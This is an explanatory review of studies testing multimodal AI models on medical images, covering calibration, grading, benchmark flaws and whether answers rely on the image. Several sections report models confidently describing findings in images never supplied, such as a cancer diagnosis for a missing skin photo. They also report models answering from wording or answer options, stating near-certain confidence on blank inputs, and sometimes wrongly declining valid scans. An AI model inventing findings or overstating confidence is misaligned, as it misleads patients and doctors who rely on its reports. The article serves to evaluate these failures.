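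Training can improve a model's confidence ratings. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), reports that a model rated with very high confidence were hardly more accurate than those it rated with fairly high confidence. After training that rewarded ratings for matching the reports' accuracy, the ratings became useful for choosing which reports a doctor should check.

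### Models against hospital ward diagnoses

The most favourable comparison for the models comes from a public hospital in Johannesburg. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) collected the records of 539 inpatients and had pairs of specialists agree on a diagnosis for 300 of them. It compared ten models with the diagnoses the ward doctors recorded during care. All ten scored higher than the doctors on both diagnosis and patient safety. GPT-5.1 did best, and the doctors' answer was better than its answer in at most 18% of cases.

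This does not contradict RadLE, because the models had a different task. Along with the images, they received the radiologists' written reports and the patient's history, laboratory results and vital signs. Adding the reports raised the models' scores by only about 6% on average, so the reports don't explain most of their performance. But this doesn't show that the models read the images well, because the history and laboratory results may often have been enough for a diagnosis. The models were also compared with busy ward doctors instead of radiologists.

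Another possible objection is that the graders were three of the ten AI models being tested. They scored the answers against the specialists' diagnoses. Bassett and colleagues checked for favouritism and found none. The AI graders' scores for diagnosis also correlated more closely with the specialists' scores (0.68) than a second human panel's did (0.40). The AI graders seem good enough to support the overall result, but not to rank models with similar scores.

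The researchers chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models and the ward disagreed on them, which could also have helped the models. But the ward also came last on the other 139, which were mostly a random sample. A more serious problem for the ranking of the models is that the researchers left out missing answers instead of counting them as failures. The two Claude models answered only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time.

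### Why the scores differ so widely

Published accuracy figures for GPT-4V in radiology range from 16% to 80%, according to Sussan, Brawley and colleagues (2026) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions*. Some of that spread comes from the choice of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% on RadLE, but an early version of it scored 76.0% on a radiology board exam, where the average human candidate scored 72.9%. Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) cite the exam result in *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, but warn that such structured questions may not predict performance on open-ended clinical images.

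By contrast, *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that were chosen to be hard. Each had a feature that experts expected to defeat pattern matching, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss. The systems passed 21% of the tests overall, and the best passed 8 of 32. All seven failed on 11 of the cases, and in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases most of them picked the same wrong option. These results show that asking a second chatbot is a poor safeguard on hard scans, but they are weak evidence about ordinary ones.

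Clinical history can affect accuracy as much as the choice of cases. Huppertz and colleagues found that GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 8.3% with the image alone to 29.1% when they added the patient's age, sex and main complaint. von der Stück and colleagues tested seven later models on 180 images and saw a similar rise, from 10.6% to 24.0%.

Radiologists also use the patient's history, so a test without it is unrealistic. But the history can suggest a diagnosis by itself. Huppertz and colleagues took 47 cases that GPT-4V had got right only with the history, then replaced each image with a normal one and kept the history the same. GPT-4V recognised the image as normal in 4 of them. The history can also mislead the model. GPT-4V correctly identified a dislocated shoulder from the X-ray alone, but changed its answer to a pinched tendon when told that the patient was a 58-year-old man with shoulder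 pain.

The same answers can score twice as high under a different grading rule. GPT-4V's score of 29.1% counts only its top diagnosis. It rose to 63.6% when Huppertz and colleagues also gave credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in its list of alternatives. A doctor who wants ideas to consider might care about the higher score, but the lower one is more relevant to a patient who reads only the first line of the answer.

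The question format can also change whether a system passes. Sharma and colleagues gave seven systems six cases as both multiple-choice and open questions, and the result differed between formats in 16 of 42 comparisons. They attribute this to the format, but they ran each version only once per system, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs. The format does seem to matter in a neck case, which one system passed as a multiple-choice question and all seven passed as an open one. Even there, the cause could be the grading, because a multiple-choice answer failed if the reasoning behind the correct option was faulty.

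## Whether a correct answer comes from the image

If a question describes a 70-year-old smoker who is coughing up blood, "lung cancer" is a good guess whatever the X-ray shows. An answer has image grounding if it depends on what the supplied image shows, so this guess is ungrounded even if it is correct. A grounded answer can still be wrong, for example when a model mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung.

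A model can answer from its knowledge of typical anatomy rather than from the image. It can also infer a diagnosis from the patient's history, the wording of the question or the answer options.

### Flaws behind GPT-4V's correct answers

The first detailed evidence on GPT-4V came from *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model on 207 multiple-choice questions from the picture quizzes of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-4V got 81.6% right. Nine physicians, each answering questions from their own specialty without looking anything up, got 77.8%. The difference was not statistically significant. With reference sources, the physicians got 95.2%.

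The researchers had GPT-4V describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. The physicians checked each part against the official explanation. At least one part was flawed in 35.5% of the correct answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause.

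A model can pick up the decisive feature of an image and get other details wrong, so a flawed description doesn't prove that the answer came from somewhere else. The grading was also somewhat subjective. One physician graded each question, and when a second physician graded 34 of them, the two agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47). Nobody graded the physicians' own explanations, so there is no human figure to compare with the 35.5%.

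### Exams without the pictures

A more direct test is to remove the images and see how much the score falls. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* (2025) allows a rough version of this test. It gave the image questions from four sample exams to GPT-4V, and the same questions without the images to GPT-4. Three of the exams are steps of the US medical licensing exam, and the fourth is for radiology residents.

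| Exam | Image questions | GPT-4, no images | GPT-4V, with images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, step 1 | 19 | 63.2% | 84.2% | 0.75 |
| Licensing, step 2 | 14 | 64.3% | 85.7% | 0.75 |
| Licensing, step 3 | 18 | 66.7% | 88.9% | 0.75 |
| Radiology | 26 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.37 |

On the licensing exam, a model that saw no pictures scored three quarters as high as one that did. On the radiology exam, it scored little more than a third as high. The pictures may not explain the whole gap, because the scores come from two different models. The samples are also small, so one more correct answer on the radiology exam from GPT-4, the model that saw no pictures, would raise the ratio from 0.37 to 0.42.

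Lucky guesses also raise the ratio. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, just below GPT-4's 26.9% on the radiology exam. Subtracting 25 points from both scores in each ratio lowers the radiology ratio to 0.04 but the step 1 ratio only to 0.65, so the two exams differ more than they do in the table.

*Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* tested GPT-4V with and without images, which avoided the problem of comparing two models. The images did not improve the model's accuracy. From the text alone, it correctly answered 76 of 98 clinical questions, which came with a patient history.

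GPT-4V often had the medical knowledge it needed. In the US study, expert-written hints raised its score on another 150 image questions from 63% to 86%. The hints typically described the image in words, but they were written to steer students toward the answer, so they may have helped in other ways.

### Microsoft's stress tests

Later models also did well without images. In a Microsoft study, *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6% on NEJM quizzes and from 86.6% to 82.9% on quizzes from another medical journal, JAMA.

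The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would score 20%. It probably beat guessing without the images partly through memory, since the quizzes are online, and partly through the answer options. Shuffling the options lowered its score without images to 32.0%, and replacing all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions lowered it to 20.0%.

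With the images present, the same replacement raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%. Gu and colleagues see this as a sign that the model works by elimination. But it is also good evidence that GPT-5 uses the images, because it scored no better than chance with the options alone. The task was admittedly easy, since the wrong options had nothing to do with the picture.

In another test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as brittle visual reasoning. The reasoning is brittle, but GPT-5 still followed the new picture about half the time, while a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored at most about 17%. Some of the new pictures may also have been harder.

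A large drop in accuracy can also come from refusals. Without images, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions because it often declined to answer. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 percentage points, largely because of refusals, while GPT-5-mini's fell by 8.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.6 and Gemini 2.0's by 2.4. They interpret GPT-4o's drop as the strongest sign of grounding in the images. Refusing was the right response, but it shows only that GPT-4o detected that the image was missing, not that it reads real images better than the other models do. The other models often invented findings. GPT-5-mini, for example, described a slow heartbeat on an ECG it had not received.

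### The MIRAGE study

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the user never supplied. They asked 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

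The invented findings tended to be alarming. The researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached when none was and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The model diagnosed diseases more often than it gave normal results and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. A patient whose skin photo fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis. Consumer chat apps produced fewer mirages than the developer interfaces, but the difference disappeared when the prompt mentioned an attachment.

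The study also defines a model's mirage score as its accuracy on a test without the images divided by its accuracy with them. Four models averaged 70–80% across six tests. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests toward the top.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model (3 billion parameters) that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percentage points on average. *ReXVQA* (2025), the original paper on the test, had reported that the medical model MedGemma scored 83.8% on 200 cases, while three human readers scored between 65.7% and 77.3%.

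The AI critic Gary Marcus called the study "damning", and in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* he argues that a top rank without any images means something is "deeply wrong". The test is clearly flawed. The small model had learned from 100,000 examples which answers tend to go with which questions, and radiologists don't get that practice. This doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the X-rays, but it makes MedGemma's win over the human readers poor evidence that it read them better.

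### What a mirage score can show

A doctor who could guess 60% of a quiz's diagnoses from the histories alone and gets 80% right with the scans would have a mirage score of 75% (60/80), even if they studied every scan carefully. A high mirage score shows that a test-taker can do well without the images, but not that a model ignores them when it has them. Asadi and colleagues accept this and write that they "do not claim that models never use images".

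Mirage scores don't correct for guessing either. On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both results lowers the mirage score to 57%. The problem is worse for yes/no questions. A model that needs the image for every question but scores 70% with it would also have a mirage score of 71%, because it would get half the questions right by guessing without the image.

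One of the study's broader claims also seems too strong. Asadi and colleagues report that in every pairing of model and test, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. But in their own counts for the microscopy test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts may come from a separate run.

They propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of the microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the rest correctly. But the method also deletes good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, it would remove about 49% of any test (1 − 0.8³), even if every question required the image. The deleted questions included at least about 148 that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image and right with it.

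To learn whether a particular model uses an image, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Chest X-rays from the wrong patient

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether correct answers came from the image, using 2,548 yes/no questions. If a model correctly said that an X-ray showed pneumonia, they replaced the X-ray with one from another patient with pneumonia, and then with one from a patient without it. An answer based on the image should stay the same after the first swap and change after the second.

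The five multimodal models they tested behaved very differently:

- LLaVA-Med answered yes to everything, whatever the X-ray.
- Mistral Small 4 changed 13.6% of its correct answers when the finding stayed the same and 15.0% when it was reversed, so its changes had little to do with the finding.
- Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 changed 22–26% when the finding stayed the same and 48–54% when it was reversed.

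The last three models clearly use the image, but they kept about half of the answers that the new X-ray made wrong. The swap can't show whether a model overlooked the new image or misread it.

The study also found a problem with tests that only remove the image. When Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 received random noise or a photo of a cat, they either declined to answer or answered "no", so their accuracy depended on how many questions had "no" as the correct answer. That proportion can also make a mirage score high or low.

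These differences did not show up in ordinary accuracy. A version of MedGemma that received only the question scored 55.3% overall, better than two of the multimodal models. It scored 91.8% on a set where every finding was present, because it nearly always answered yes. On questions that required the image, Gemma 4 beat this question-only version by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on yes cases and on no cases. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a balanced set of 200 cases, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

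Even good readers don't depend on a single spot in the image. When the researchers blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, one of the two radiologists changed 13% of their correct answers and the other changed 38%. The three models that use the image changed 21–28% of theirs. An answer that doesn't change may still come from the rest of the X-ray.

### Mammograms and "none of the above"

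Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four small models to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides follow-up. They added a "none of the above" option, then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photo or a blank image, or removed it.

MedGemma never chose "none of the above", with or without a mammogram. InternVL3 chose it for 13.7% of the real mammograms and 91.0% of the invalid inputs, so it usually detected invalid inputs. But it rated only about 8% of the real mammograms correctly.

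The models still rated their confidence in their answers at around 90–100 out of 100 without a valid mammogram. Shuffling the answer options and adding filler options changed 40–99% of the answers, so order alone may not be responsible. On the BI-RADS task, none of the four models did as well as a program that always gives the most common rating.

### Why models learn to skip the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models are trained. Training rewards a model for predicting the correct answer. The most it can gain by using the image is the uncertainty that the image removes once the question is known:

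gain from the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image, and H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the answer to a question is yes half the time, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a perfect reading of the image removes all of it. If the answer is yes 90% of the time, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits. A model therefore gains less from learning to use the image when the answers are more predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn to decline to answer in those cases.

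Ahmed and colleagues trained models on each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one, and taught them to decline in the last three cases. Across 10 base models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But one model, trained four times, also wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, which is what a hospital mix-up would produce.

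None of these tests included the leading commercial models of late 2026. The best evidence that those models' answers come from the images is a test by Callaghan and colleagues, in which models judged whether two brain scans were aligned. They asked the same question about aligned and misaligned pairs, so the text could not reveal the answer, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score in the easiest format must have come from the images. But the task included no patient history, so it doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra does when the history suggests one diagnosis and the scan suggests another.
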